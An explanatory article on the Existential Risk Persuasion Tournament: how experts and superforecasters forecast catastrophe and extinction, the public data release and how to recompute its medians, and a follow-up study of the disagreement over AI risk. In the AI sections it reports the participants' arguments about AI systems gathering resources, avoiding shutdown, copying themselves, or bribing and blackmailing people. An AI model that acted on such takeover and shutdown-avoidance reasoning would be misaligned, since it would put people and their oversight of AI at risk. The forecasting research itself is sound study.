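# The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT): its public data and the analyses built on it

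## What was the tournament, and what did its forecasters predict?

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) was a forecasting contest that ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants estimated how likely humanity is to suffer a catastrophe or die out by 2030, 2050 and 2100, gave written reasons, and argued with one another. Eighty-nine were superforecasters, generalists with a record of unusually accurate short-run forecasts, mostly about geopolitics and economics. The other 80 were experts: 32 on AI, 15 on long-run risk in general, 12 on biological risk, 12 on nuclear risk and 9 on climate.

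The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make forecasts better and more useful, ran the tournament. Its leaders are Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose earlier tournaments identified the first superforecasters; Ezra Karger, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago; and Josh Rosenberg. Karger explained the project's origins to Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. When he and Tetlock applied for a grant in 2021, the most quoted estimates of existential risk were the philosopher Toby Ord's personal ones, published in his book *The Precipice*. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at about one in six, and the chance of one caused by AI at one in ten. Surveys of individual risks existed, but their definitions differed too much for the answers to be compared.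 Karger and Tetlock wanted several groups of people to answer the same carefully worded questions about all the main risks.

### Why long-run risks are hard to forecast

An ordinary forecasting tournament depends on feedback. People give probabilities, the organisers wait for the outcomes, and the most accurate forecasters win money. The payment usually follows a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters do best, on average, by reporting what they really believe. A simple example is the Brier score, which penalises a forecast of probability p by (1 − p)² if the event happens and by p² if it doesn't. Someone who believes the true chance is q has an expected penalty of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p equals q.

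Very little of this works for questions about 2100. A bonus paid eight decades later gives forecasters little incentive, and nobody could collect it if humans went extinct. Before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that standard tournaments are poorly suited to this subject because feedback on accuracy is slow and good short-run proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find.

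Forecasts of rare events are even harder to evaluate. Suppose one person puts a risk at 1% and another at 0.01%, and the event does not happen. Their Brier penalties are 0.0001 and 0.00000001. The first forecast was a hundred times higher than the second, yet the scores are practically the same, and it would take a great many such questions to tell who was better calibrated. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that most research on forecasting skill comes from questions whose true probabilities lie somewhere between 20% and 80%. A good record on those questions is some reason to trust one person's 0.4% over another's 3%, but it requires extrapolating to much less likely events.

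### Four stages and three kinds of payment

Everyone had to answer the core questions about catastrophe and extinction. Each participant also received a random subset of 45 shorter-run questions, on topics such as AI spending or the state of democracy, and could answer more. The organisers asked recruits for at least three hours a week over 12 to 16 weeks, and offered between $2,000 and $10,000 depending on engagement and accuracy.

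The contest then went through four stages, which Karger described to Rodriguez and Harris:

1. Each person forecast alone, without seeing anyone else's numbers.
2. Participants joined teams of their own kind, superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts from all the fields, and revised their forecasts.
3. FRI merged the teams so that superforecasters and experts worked side by side, and participants revised again.
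4. Each team looked at the forecasts of other teams and updated if it learned something new.

At every stage participants wrote rationales, the reasons behind their numbers. By Karger's estimate the written record came to more than five million words.

FRI held part of its grant in escrow to pay bonuses in 2024 and 2030 for accurate forecasts on the questions that would have resolved by then, scored with a proper scoring rule. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the 38 questions whose outcomes are now known. To reward persuasion, FRI gave cash prizes to the people whose comments and explanations their teammates voted most useful. These votes are an imperfect measure of persuasion, since teammates can find a comment useful even if it doesn't change the mind of anyone who disagrees, and during the second stage all of a person's teammates came from the same camp.

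FRI wanted to score forecasts for dates after 2030 without waiting for the outcomes, so it used intersubjective forecasts, in which participants gave their own probability and then predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say. FRI rewarded the predictions that came closest to the groups' actual answers, a method known as reciprocal scoring. The rationale is that if the target group is good at forecasting, the best way to predict its answer is to work out the right answer yourself.

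An earlier experiment by Karger and collaborators provides some evidence for this. They divided 1,500 members of the public into three groups and gave them short-run questions. One group reported its beliefs without payment, another was paid for accuracy against the real outcomes, and the third was paid for matching the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. The two paid groups were about equally accurate, and both beat the unpaid one. But the superforecasters were themselves aiming for accuracy against real outcomes, as the review *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out, so the experiment was closer to a test of copying a reliable proxy than of two groups predicting each other's forecasts. In the XPT's questions about 2050 and 2100, the forecasts that participants tried to match were not themselves scored against real outcomes.

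The long-run numbers that people quote from the XPT are participants' own beliefs. Karger was clear that FRI did not pay for those. It paid for guesses about other people's beliefs. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with FRI, lists incentives as a difference between the XPT and earlier expert surveys. That is a fair description of the tournament, but the incentives applied only indirectly to the long-run numbers.

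### What they predicted for 2100

The XPT counted an event as a catastrophe if it killed more than 10% of humans within five years. It defined extinction as either the end of the species or a fall in the world population below 5,000. So a war that left ten thousand survivors would be a catastrophe but not extinction, and a future in which billions of people lived on but permanently lost control of their fate would be neither. Ord's estimates cover that last kind of outcome, which is one reason not to compare them directly with the XPT's.

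These are the median forecasts, meaning that half of each group gave a higher number and half a lower one:

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The figures for all causes come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* and the AI figures from Hadshar. In the AI rows "experts" means domain experts, the people forecasting in their own field, and only about 30 of them answered. (Hadshar's post gives the group sizes as 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The same post records 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions, so the totals must be the wrong way round.)

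The AI experts' median forecast for AI-caused extinction by 2030 was 0.02%, and the superforecasters' was 0.0001%. Both groups expected most of the century's AI risk to come after 2050.

In percentage points, the experts and superforecasters disagreed most about AI, where their forecasts of catastrophe were almost ten points apart. FRI reports that they were closest on nuclear war. As ratios, though, their disagreements about extinction from the two risks were similar. The AI experts' probability of extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters', and the nuclear experts' probability of extinction from nuclear war, 0.55%, was more than seven times the superforecasters' 0.074%. The ratio matters to someone multiplying a probability by a loss, while the probability itself matters to someone who wants to know whether a risk is above 1%.

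The two groups gave nearly identical median forecasts, about 0.004%, for extinction from causes outside human control, such as asteroids. This counts against the explanation that experts are just more alarmed about everything or worse with small numbers. This risk also has the best historical record to work from, and the groups disagreed about risks that had no base rate.

The superforecasters' ranking of risks also depends on whether the threshold is catastrophe or extinction. They thought a nuclear catastrophe (4%) was nearly twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but that extinction from AI was about five times as likely as extinction from nuclear war. Other causes are harder to compare. FRI left engineered and natural pathogens out of the main tournament because its funders worried about spreading dangerous information, and asked about them in a separate survey afterwards. It did not ask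 for a catastrophe or extinction figure for climate change because climate experts advised that the damage would come too slowly to meet the five-year test.

Individual forecasts were strongly correlated across topics, so people who gave high numbers for AI also tended to give high numbers for pathogens and nuclear weapons. People who were better at predicting others' forecasts, which is what reciprocal scoring measures, gave lower numbers. The top fifth of AI experts on reciprocal scoring had a median of 0.24% for AI extinction, compared with 3% for AI experts as a whole. This is weak evidence for the sceptics' view, partly because that top fifth was only five people. Hadshar also notes that the superforecasters' advantage in reciprocal scoring came entirely from predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members have spent years discussing forecasts with each other.

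### Four months of argument, little movement

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the peer-reviewed account of the tournament, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) conclude that neither side materially changed the other's views, despite the incentives. Later studies of the disagreement address why.

The clearest exception is AI extinction by 2100. In the first stage, before anyone had talked, the AI experts' median was 6% and the superforecasters' was 0.5%. By the end, the medians were 3% and 0.38%. The gap halved from 5.5 percentage points to about 2.6, but the ratio fell only from twelvefold to eightfold, and almost all of the movement came from the experts. Karger put little weight on the change when speaking to Rodriguez and Harris. It passes the usual test of statistical significance only if the forecasts are independent of one another, which they can hardly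 be after months of discussion, and news during the summer may have reassured the experts as much as any argument did. Too few people gave both an early and a late forecast on the short-run questions to show whether views converged there, which Karger called a flaw of the project.

Only 39 of the 80 experts finished all four stages, compared with 72 of the 89 superforecasters. The superforecasters' AI medians include forecasts from 88 people, so some of those people must have left early. Anyone who left early missed part of the debate that was supposed to change their mind, so counting their last forecast will make the group look more stubborn than it was. Karger conceded that dropout was a big problem for measuring changes in belief. He worried less about its effect on the final forecasts, because he observed that those who stayed barely moved and guessed that those who left probably wouldn't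 have moved either.

### How far "the experts" stand for their fields

FRI recruited experts by writing to academic laboratories, companies and think tanks, and by asking its professional contacts to pass on the invitation. About 500 people applied. Two analysts independently reviewed applicants' publications and work history to judge who was an expert and in which field, and a third settled disagreements. FRI selected more AI specialists than climate specialists because the tournament had more questions about AI.

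Karger called the result "a convenience sample", and FRI's full report cautions that those who signed up "cannot be claimed to be a representative" group of experts in each field. It also reports that about 42% of the experts, and 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement devoted to doing as much good as possible, parts of which have long treated AI as one of the gravest threats to humanity. Attending a meetup does not make someone a believer, but the share of all AI researchers or nuclear analysts who have attended one is very likely lower than 42%. Some of the gap between the two columns of the table may therefore reflect differences in social circles rather than in expertise.

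One reader, commenting under FRI's announcement, thought the caveat was too vague because it didn't specify how the sample might be skewed. The commenter suggested that personality might play a part. Arguing about the end of the world for months, apparently without pay, is a normal hobby for a superforecaster but an odd choice for a working scientist, so the scientists who agree to do it may be unusually open to strange conclusions. The dropout figures are consistent with this explanation, but they are equally consistent with experts being busy.

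Selection could also have worked the other way. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the most worried experts may have been too busy reducing the risks to spend 50 hours forecasting them. Three superforecasters declined to take part because they thought the experts were wrong and the exercise would bore them, which would leave the remaining superforecasters somewhat more worried than superforecasters in general. Karger was reassured that the experts' forecasts resemble those in earlier studies, but the resemblance helps only to the extent that those studies drew on different people.

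The number of experts in each field was also small. Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, used the XPT's pathogen forecasts to ask whether faster science does more harm than good. He treated the trends in them as weak evidence, partly because the forecasts came from little more than a dozen biosecurity experts. When Karger compared the XPT with the AI Impacts surveys, which invite a defined list of computer science authors, he granted that those surveys have the advantage of a known population, although busy or uninterested people drop out of them too.

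## What does the data release contain, and how can it be used?

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) published the individual forecasts behind these medians, so anyone can check how much a group's median depends on a few people. The forecasts are in *xpt-lib*, a repository on FRI's account on the code-sharing site GitHub. It also contains a package for R, a statistical programming language, and the code behind FRI's full 2023 report. The same account hosts the data from a later study of the AI disagreement.

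To use the package, a reader downloads the repository, runs `devtools::install()` in its folder and loads it with `library(xpt)`. The data are CSV files, so someone who only wants the numbers can open them in any spreadsheet program without installing the package.

| File or folder | Contents |
|---|---|
| main.R | Code that runs every analysis in the report |
| QuestionInfo.csv | Full wording of the questions, the rules for resolving them, and clarifications that FRI sent to forecasters |
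| questionMetadata.csv | Each question's resolution year, type and units |
| forecasts_anon.csv | The forecasts of experts and superforecasters |
| supers_anon.csv | The superforecasters' user IDs |
| expertsG1_anon.csv | The experts' user IDs and their specialty or specialties |
| public-survey | Responses to a survey of the public, in three parts |
| survey_column_matches.csv | A key that links the survey's columns to the tournament's questions |

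A few details of the questions appear only in the report, so it's worth keeping the PDF open next to the files.

GitHub detects two licence files, one with the permissive MIT licence and one that it can't classify. R packages under the MIT licence commonly have two such files, and the second usually contains just a year and the copyright holder's name. The README, the repository's introductory page, gives no separate terms for the data.

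### Changes for anonymity, and known faults

To protect participants' anonymity, FRI removed the time of day from the forecasts and left only the calendar date. The original code relied on exact times, so FRI added three variables to do the same job:

- `forecastId` marks numbers that the code treats as one forecast, such as several quantiles of the same answer.
- `stage` gives the stage of the tournament in which the person submitted the forecast.
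- `timestampId` replaces each recorded time with a number that preserves the order.

With these, a user can still find someone's last forecast, but can't tell how far apart two forecasts on the same day were made. The README spells the first and third names both with and without the capital letter, so it's best to check the column headings before writing code.

Some questions asked forecasters for a median and the 5th, 25th, 75th and 95th percentiles of their own uncertainty. The main fault FRI reports is that the tournament's website occasionally logged these quantiles a few seconds apart, as though they were separate submissions. FRI's code corrects for this, but in a handful of cases the correction throws out valid forecasts.

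Rerunning the code also gives slightly different results from the report in a few places. FRI attributes this to differences in how statistical programs store very large numbers. For example, one question asked when at least half of US adults would first say that worry about the long-term future had put them off having children, or having more. According to Williams, who wrote up the tournament's more general questions with FRI, the experts' median answer was the year 2400, but the top of their range was the year 10²¹⁰. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps only about 16 significant digits, so it can't store a number like that exactly. The core questions about catastrophe and extinction ask for probabilities, which never exceed 100%, so this problem should barely affect them.

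### Where the arguments are

The README lists no file of rationales, so a reader can download each anonymous participant's predictions but not their written explanations.

FRI has published the forecasters' rationales in summary form. Williams explains that each team combined its members' rationales into a shared wiki, which set out the strongest argument for the team's median, the case for plausible higher and lower forecasts, and the main disagreements. FRI's 754-page report summarises and quotes this material question by question. For example, it has about six pages on extinction from nuclear war, covering the arguments for high and low estimates and what divided the forecasters. FRI's forum posts do the same more briefly. Williams warns that the arguments in these posts are not exhaustive and do not represent a consensus.

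Readers can use these summaries to find out which considerations came up. For example, both groups gave about a 6% chance that, by 2100, world production of the main crops would fall by at least 70% within a three-year period. Williams reports that most forecasters thought nuclear war was the most likely cause, and that several teams cited the same 2022 study of its effects on agriculture. But the summaries don't connect arguments to user IDs, so an outsider can't test whether the people who relied on that study gave higher forecasts than their teammates, or whether anyone changed a forecast after reading a particular comment.

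FRI can run such tests. In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, Morris (2023) described a plan to identify which types of argument go with accurate forecasts, and whether optimists or pessimists reason better. The raw text may still be difficult to work with. One participant, commenting under FRI's announcement of the report, recalled that most people's notes took effort to read and often seemed hastily written.

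### From the raw forecasts to a group's median

Suppose someone wants to recompute the superforecasters' median for extinction caused by AI by 2100. The steps are these:

1. Find the question in QuestionInfo.csv, read its definition, and look up its units in questionMetadata.csv. A value of 0.4 could mean 0.4% or 40%.
2. Select the rows for that question and date in forecasts_anon.csv.
3. Sort each person's rows by `timestampId` and keep the last one. This includes people who left the tournament early. To see what people thought before any discussion, keep only the first stage before sorting.
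4. Match the user IDs against supers_anon.csv. For the AI experts, match them against expertsG1_anon.csv and keep those with AI as a specialty. Some experts have several specialties, so check that the match hasn't counted anyone twice.
5. Take the median, and estimate how uncertain it is by bootstrapping.

Here are five imaginary superforecasters, two of whom changed their minds:

| Person | First forecast | Last forecast |
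|---|---|---|
| A | 0.001% | 0.001% |
| B | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| C | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| D | 2% | 1% |
| E | 40% | 20% |

The median of the last forecasts is C's 0.4%. The mean is 4.3%, and nearly all of it comes from E's forecast. Using the first forecasts by mistake would give a mean of 8.5% and the same median.

Bootstrapping estimates how much the median would vary if the group had contained different people of the same sort. The computer draws five forecasts at random from the five in the table, returning each to the pool before the next draw. It might draw A, B, B, C and E, whose median is 0.1%. It repeats this thousands of times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the medians. In R:

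```r
x <- c(0.001, 0.1, 0.4, 1, 20)
m <- replicate(10000, median(sample(x, replace = TRUE)))
quantile(m, c(0.025, 0.975))
```

The resulting 95% interval runs from 0.001% to 20%, the whole range of the data, because five forecasts are too few to estimate the median precisely. About 6% of the draws have A's forecast as their median and another 6% have E's, so the interval can't exclude either.

### Median or mean?

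The real forecasts are as lopsided as the imaginary ones. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, pooled the forecasts of all participants, experts and superforecasters together. To compare risks on an annual basis, he converted each person's probability of extinction by 2100, R, into a constant yearly risk r over the 78 years from 2023:

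$$r = 1 - (1 - R)^{1/78}$$

For extinction caused by AI, the median was 0.0129% a year and the mean 0.120%, more than nine times as high. The geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the forecasts, was lower than both at 0.0055%. (The annual figures are useful for comparing people, but they aren't forecasts for any particular year, because the conversion spreads the risk evenly over the century.)

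Whether the median or the mean is the better forecast depends on its purpose. The median describes what a person in the middle of the group believed, and one extreme answer can't move it far. But if a policymaker thinks that A, B, C, D and E are equally likely to be right, the policymaker's own probability should be the mean, 4.3%, because it accounts for the one in five chance that E is right and the risk is 20%, which the median would ignore. However, the highest answer can strongly affect the mean, and the person who gave it may have thought about it least. FRI reports medians, and the mean of the same answers can be about ten times larger, which matters when using its figures to calculate expected losses.

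The geometric mean, by contrast, is sensitive to very low forecasts. If A had said 0.0000001% instead of 0.001%, the median would stay at 0.4% and the mean would hardly change, but the geometric mean would fall from 0.24% to 0.04%. A single forecast of zero makes the geometric mean zero.

Grilo found that 7 of the 163 forecasts of extinction from AI were exactly 0, as were 10 of the 161 for nuclear war. He left them out, arguing that nobody can be infinitely confident that humans will survive, though he supposed that the forecasters meant only an astronomically small risk. He is probably right about what they meant, but that is also a reason to keep the zeros. Superforecasters gave six of the seven zeros on AI, and dropping the most sceptical answers raises every average. The median can include the zeros because it depends only on their being the lowest forecasts, not on how small they are.

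### What a narrow interval means

FRI prints a bootstrapped interval next to each median, and some of these intervals look surprisingly narrow. A commenter under FRI's announcement noticed that for extinction from any cause by 2100, the upper end of the superforecasters' 95% interval was only about twice the lower end. The superforecasters still disagreed widely, and the narrow interval doesn't show that they were fairly sure of the answer. In Grilo's pooled data, the 5th percentile of the forecasts for the same question corresponds to a risk of about 1 in 100,000 by 2100 and the 95th percentile to about 49%.

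The imaginary group shows how both can be true. If each of the five people were replaced by 25 who gave the same forecast, there would be 125 forecasts. About 1% of the bootstrap draws would have a median below 0.4% and about 1% a median above it, so the 95% interval would run from 0.4% to 0.4%. Yet a fifth of the group would still put the risk at 1 in 100,000, and another fifth at 1 in 5.

For a large group with a smooth spread of answers, the standard error of the median m is roughly

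$$\frac{1}{2 f(m)\sqrt{n}}$$

where n is the number of people and f(m) measures how densely their answers cluster around the median. The extreme answers don't appear in the formula. Another commenter on the announcement made this point about the XPT, and added that forecasters tend to round their answers, which piles them up on popular values and can make the interval narrower still.

The questions that asked for percentiles best show how uncertain individual forecasters were. When asked for the year in which humans will go extinct, the superforecasters gave a median of 15,000, and Williams reports that their typical 90% range ran from 2250 to 1,640,000. That range describes the forecasters' own uncertainty, whereas a bootstrapped interval around the year 15,000 would describe only how precisely the answers of 89 people estimate their group's median.

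The intervals are probably too narrow even for that purpose. Simple bootstrapping treats the forecasts as independent, but participants spent months discussing them in teams, so 88 forecasts probably contain less information than 88 independent ones would. The usual remedy is to draw whole teams at random instead of individuals, but the README's file descriptions don't mention team membership. Bootstrapping also can't correct for how FRI recruited people, because it simulates drawing more participants like the ones who signed up.

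Outside reviewers seem to have wanted more statistical analysis. The Unjournal, which publishes evaluations of research, released *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* at the end of July 2024 and *Evaluation 2* three days later. In a comment on FRI's announcement, it said that the later journal article had left several of the evaluators' larger suggestions unimplemented, including a request for further statistical metrics and inference. The Unjournal had asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to compare the two versions of the paper, and this assessment was Claude's. The Unjournal acknowledged that Claude or the evaluators might have been wrong.

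### The public survey, and what happened when FRI asked for odds

The public-survey folder contains the results of a survey that FRI ran alongside the tournament. FRI asked 912 college graduates, mostly from the UK and the US, some of the same questions. Their median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5%, close to the experts' 6%, and their median for extinction caused by AI was 2%.

In a follow-up survey, FRI showed the same sample ten examples of probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It then asked for their estimates again, this time as "a 1-in-X chance". The median for extinction from any cause fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million, a factor of 750,000, and the median for extinction from AI fell to 1 in 30 million.

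FRI changed two things at once, so the result doesn't show whether the odds format or the examples caused the difference. Commenters on FRI's announcement disagreed about the cause. Some thought that people associate odds with lotteries and percentages with elections, and answer accordingly. Others suspected the examples, especially the very unlikely ones, and one suggested separating the two explanations by showing one group the rare events as percentages and another group more ordinary events as odds.

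For users of the tournament data, it matters more whether experts and superforecasters would have shifted in the same way. An FRI employee, replying in a personal capacity, thought they would have shifted less, because most of the experts had already formed views on these risks and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. The commenter who had raised the problem accepted this but pointed out that a smaller shift could still change the tournament's figures drastically, for example if the new format lowered superforecasters' answers by three orders of magnitude and experts' by four.

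The tournament data give the employee's side some support. Superforecasters put extinction from AI by 2030 at 0.0001%, or one in a million, so the percentage format evidently didn't stop them from writing very small numbers. The public's answers also look less considered in other ways. Their median year of extinction was 2500, but their median for the number of people still to be born was 9 billion, which would take only 70 years at the current rate of about 130 million births a year. Williams couldn't explain the discrepancy because the survey didn't ask for reasons. This evidence can't replace a test of the odds format on the experts, whose 3% for extinction from AI is the figure most open to the objection.

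The wording of the extinction questions may also have affected the experts' and superforecasters' answers. In a comment on Morris's post, Grilo calculated that 99.99994% of humanity would have to die to reach the XPT's population threshold for extinction. He suspected that many forecasters were imagining losses of 99% to 99.99%, which would leave between 800,000 and 80 million people alive, and he suggested asking about several levels in between. For small probabilities, Morris proposed asking people whether a risk is higher or lower than another, such as the risk of being struck by lightning.

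## Why did experts and superforecasters disagree about AI risk?

FRI recorded the arguments most fully in a follow-up study in April and May 2023, reported in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 XPT sceptics, picked partly for the quality of their rationales, and 11 people who were much more concerned about AI.

The sceptics mainly argued that extinction requires a long series of things to go wrong. Someone has to build an AI far more capable than people, the AI has to acquire a goal that gives it a reason to kill everyone, people have to fail to stop it, and it then has to reach every survivor. The concerned participants countered that survival requires many things to go right. Researchers have to solve the alignment problem, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend, and competing companies and governments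 have to be careful enough to use the solution.

The starting point matters a great deal. Suppose, for illustration, that extinction takes four steps, each with a 20% chance. The risk is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. Now suppose that survival takes three things, each with a 90% chance. Survival then has a probability of 0.9³, or 73%, and the risk is 27%. None of these inputs looks extreme, but the second risk is about 170 times the first. (In both calculations each probability has to be conditional on the earlier steps. An AI that can escape human control may also be good at whatever comes next, so multiplying unconditional guesses can make the risk look too small.)

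The two sides also disagreed about what would motivate an AI. Many in the concerned group expected instrumental convergence, in which agents with very different aims adopt the same intermediate goals, such as gathering resources and avoiding shutdown. An AI that was indifferent to people could then kill them as a side effect of using up the Earth's resources, or because they might interfere. The sceptics accepted that instrumental convergence was possible but wanted to see it in real systems. They pointed out that deception and violence use resources and carry risks. One sceptic compared humanity to cockroaches, which people kill in their kitchens but don't try to exterminate worldwide.

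On timing, the sceptics expected slow adoption and slow progress in robotics, and thought new breakthroughs would be needed. The concerned group thought that human-level AI would speed up AI research, and that an AI could act on the physical world by bribing or blackmailing people.

### Biased reasoning, or tired participants?

These arguments were available during the XPT, yet participants barely changed their forecasts over four months of discussion. Karger and colleagues think this would be puzzling if participants were ideal Bayesians, who revise their probabilities exactly as the evidence warrants. They find it less puzzling if participants were looking for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, and did so more freely on questions where they would not soon be proved wrong. As support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme long-run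 forecasts but not short-run ones, and overestimated how worried others were.

Both findings have more innocent explanations. Someone who sincerely expects the danger to arrive after 2050, as both groups did, will also give ordinary short-run forecasts and alarming long-run ones. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) paid participants for accurately predicting other people's forecasts, so overestimating them cost money and was probably a sincere mistake. It could come from spending time mainly with people who agree. Rosenberg and colleagues quote one participant who had spent so long on the forum LessWrong that they had mostly forgotten there were smart people who thought recent AI progress was hype. Accuracy doesn't help to identify the biased side either, since FRI later found no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk.

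Critics of the XPT offered the simpler explanation that participants hardly engaged. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many had never met the arguments about AI extinction before, and that a couple of months of discussion, split with a dozen other questions, was too little time to absorb them. One participant recalled that comments and chat messages dwindled as the tournament went on. Many experts left before the end. If this explanation is right, more time and better opponents should bring the groups' forecasts closer together.

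### Eight weeks with the other side

The 2023 study was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out what divides them. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had put the probability of human extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study, recommended or approved the participants who were concerned about AI risk.

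The sceptics began with a reading list on AI risk and could question specialists from Google DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a one-to-one video call with someone from the other group, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes (questions whose answers would change their minds). FRI paid participants by the hour, and the median sceptic worked for 80 hours, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant.

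The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with a world population below one million or a world economy below $1 trillion a year. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

The debate contributed little even to this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them attributed the change to the response of governments and the public to AI, which had increased after GPT-4's release that spring. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and one corrected a typo. One of the four initially made a larger cut, then doubled the lowered forecast because most other people's forecasts were higher.

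Rosenberg and colleagues also asked each group to summarise the other side's best arguments. The summaries mostly matched what the other side had written, which counts against the idea that the groups were talking past each other. But a commenter under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the study noticed that the sceptics' summary left out the argument that survival needs many things to go right, which is how modest doubts can add up to a 27% risk. Some participants also thought the other group had misunderstood them.

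Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against poor engagement as an explanation for the disagreement "moderate" in their report's summary and "strong" in its conclusion. "Moderate" seems right. The study can't show how hard people worked in the XPT, but it makes it unlikely that more effort would have closed the gap.

### Measuring a crux

Perhaps the groups expected different things to happen in the next few years, in which case events would settle the argument. To test this, participants and staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes. Participants then spent about ten minutes each on 33 of them and about an hour each on four, estimating how likely each event was and what they would think of AI risk if it happened. All but one of the questions resolve by 2030.

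Write U for an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 and C for the crux event. A consistent forecaster's present belief is the average of their possible future beliefs:

$$P(U) = P(C)\,P(U|C) + P(\neg C)\,P(U|\neg C)$$

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate a good crux with a concerned participant who gives U a 25% chance and C a 20% chance. Their forecast for U falls to 6.2% if C happens and rises to 29.7% if it doesn't. These numbers are consistent because 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%.

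One sceptic's forecast broke this rule during the study. They had put the risk at one in 100 million, but guessed that there was a 50% chance they would change their forecast within seven years, and that any change would almost certainly be upwards. They realised that their current forecast must be too low and raised it tenfold.

The value of information (VOI) is how much someone expects to learn from the answer. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far a new probability p is from an old one q:

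$$D(p\,\|\,q) = p\log_{10}\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log_{10}\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

$$\mathrm{VOI} = P(C)\,D\big(P(U|C)\,\|\,P(U)\big) + P(\neg C)\,D\big(P(U|\neg C)\,\|\,P(U)\big)$$

In the example, the two divergences are 0.0536 and 0.0025, so the VOI is 0.2 × 0.0536 + 0.8 × 0.0025, or about 0.0127. Finding out for certain whether the catastrophe happens would give this person the maximum VOI, 0.244. The crux's VOI is about 5% of that.

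Because the measure uses logarithms, a move from 0.1% to 0.2% counts for more than it would in percentage points. Even so, someone who forecasts 0.1% has little to learn by this measure, because they are already almost sure of the answer. Their maximum is only 0.0034, so Rosenberg and colleagues also report results as percentages of the maximum.

For each person's own best crux, the median was 5.3% of the maximum for the concerned and 9.5% for the sceptics. These figures are probably too high, because most of the forecasts were ten-minute guesses and the largest of more than 30 noisy numbers is likely to be an overestimate.

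### The best shared crux

The value of discrimination (VOD) measures whether an answer would bring two people closer together. For two people with probabilities a and b, their disagreement is the divergence in both directions:

$$J(a,b) = D(a\,\|\,b) + D(b\,\|\,a)$$

VOD is their disagreement now minus the disagreement they can expect once they know the answer:

$$\mathrm{VOD} = J(a,b) - \big[\,p\,J(a_C,b_C) + (1-p)\,J(a_{\neg C},b_{\neg C})\,\big]$$

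Here p is the probability of the crux given by the geometric mean of the two people's odds. A positive VOD means they should end up closer together, and a negative VOD means further apart.

The best shared crux was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, or a similar group would reach a particular conclusion by the end of 2030. It would have to find that the most advanced models can plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. Rosenberg and colleagues work through the pair for whom this crux had a middling effect, under the aliases Blake and Yael:

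| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2100, now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If evaluators find the capabilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |
| Chance that they find them | 15% | 31.5% | |

The combined chance of a positive finding is 22.17%. J, the measure of disagreement, is now 0.493. It would rise to 0.696 after a positive finding and fall to 0.401 otherwise, so its expected value is 0.466. This is an expected fall in disagreement of about 5.35%, and reducing the 22.7-point gap by that percentage leaves 21.48 points. Averaging the gaps in the table directly gives a similar result, 21.7 points.

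The expected gap narrows only under the combined probability. Under Yael's own estimate of 31.5%, it stays at 22.7 points, because her possible future forecasts must average out to her present one and Blake's barely change. She would expect to move towards him only if she accepted a lower probability for the finding. The 5% therefore measures how much the two disagree about the next few years. Most of their disagreement about 2100 remains under either probability.

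It also means that most of the change in estimates would come from the concerned group. The median sceptic would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1% after a positive finding, but gave such a finding only a 1% chance. Agreement was more likely to come from seven years without a positive finding, after which the concerned group would lower their estimates slightly. Some read the question differently, though, and said a positive finding would reassure them because it would show that evaluators were catching dangerous abilities in time.

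Other cruxes show how differently the groups weighed evidence. These are the medians, against starting points of 25% for the concerned and 0.1% for the sceptics:

| Event by 2030 | Chance: concerned | Chance: sceptics | Risk if it happens: concerned | Risk if it happens: sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.10% |
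| Experts chosen by the concerned group accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 5% | 2% | 0.10% |
| XPT superforecasters' median for AI risk reaches 5% | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1% |
| Major powers at war for a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% | 0.20% |

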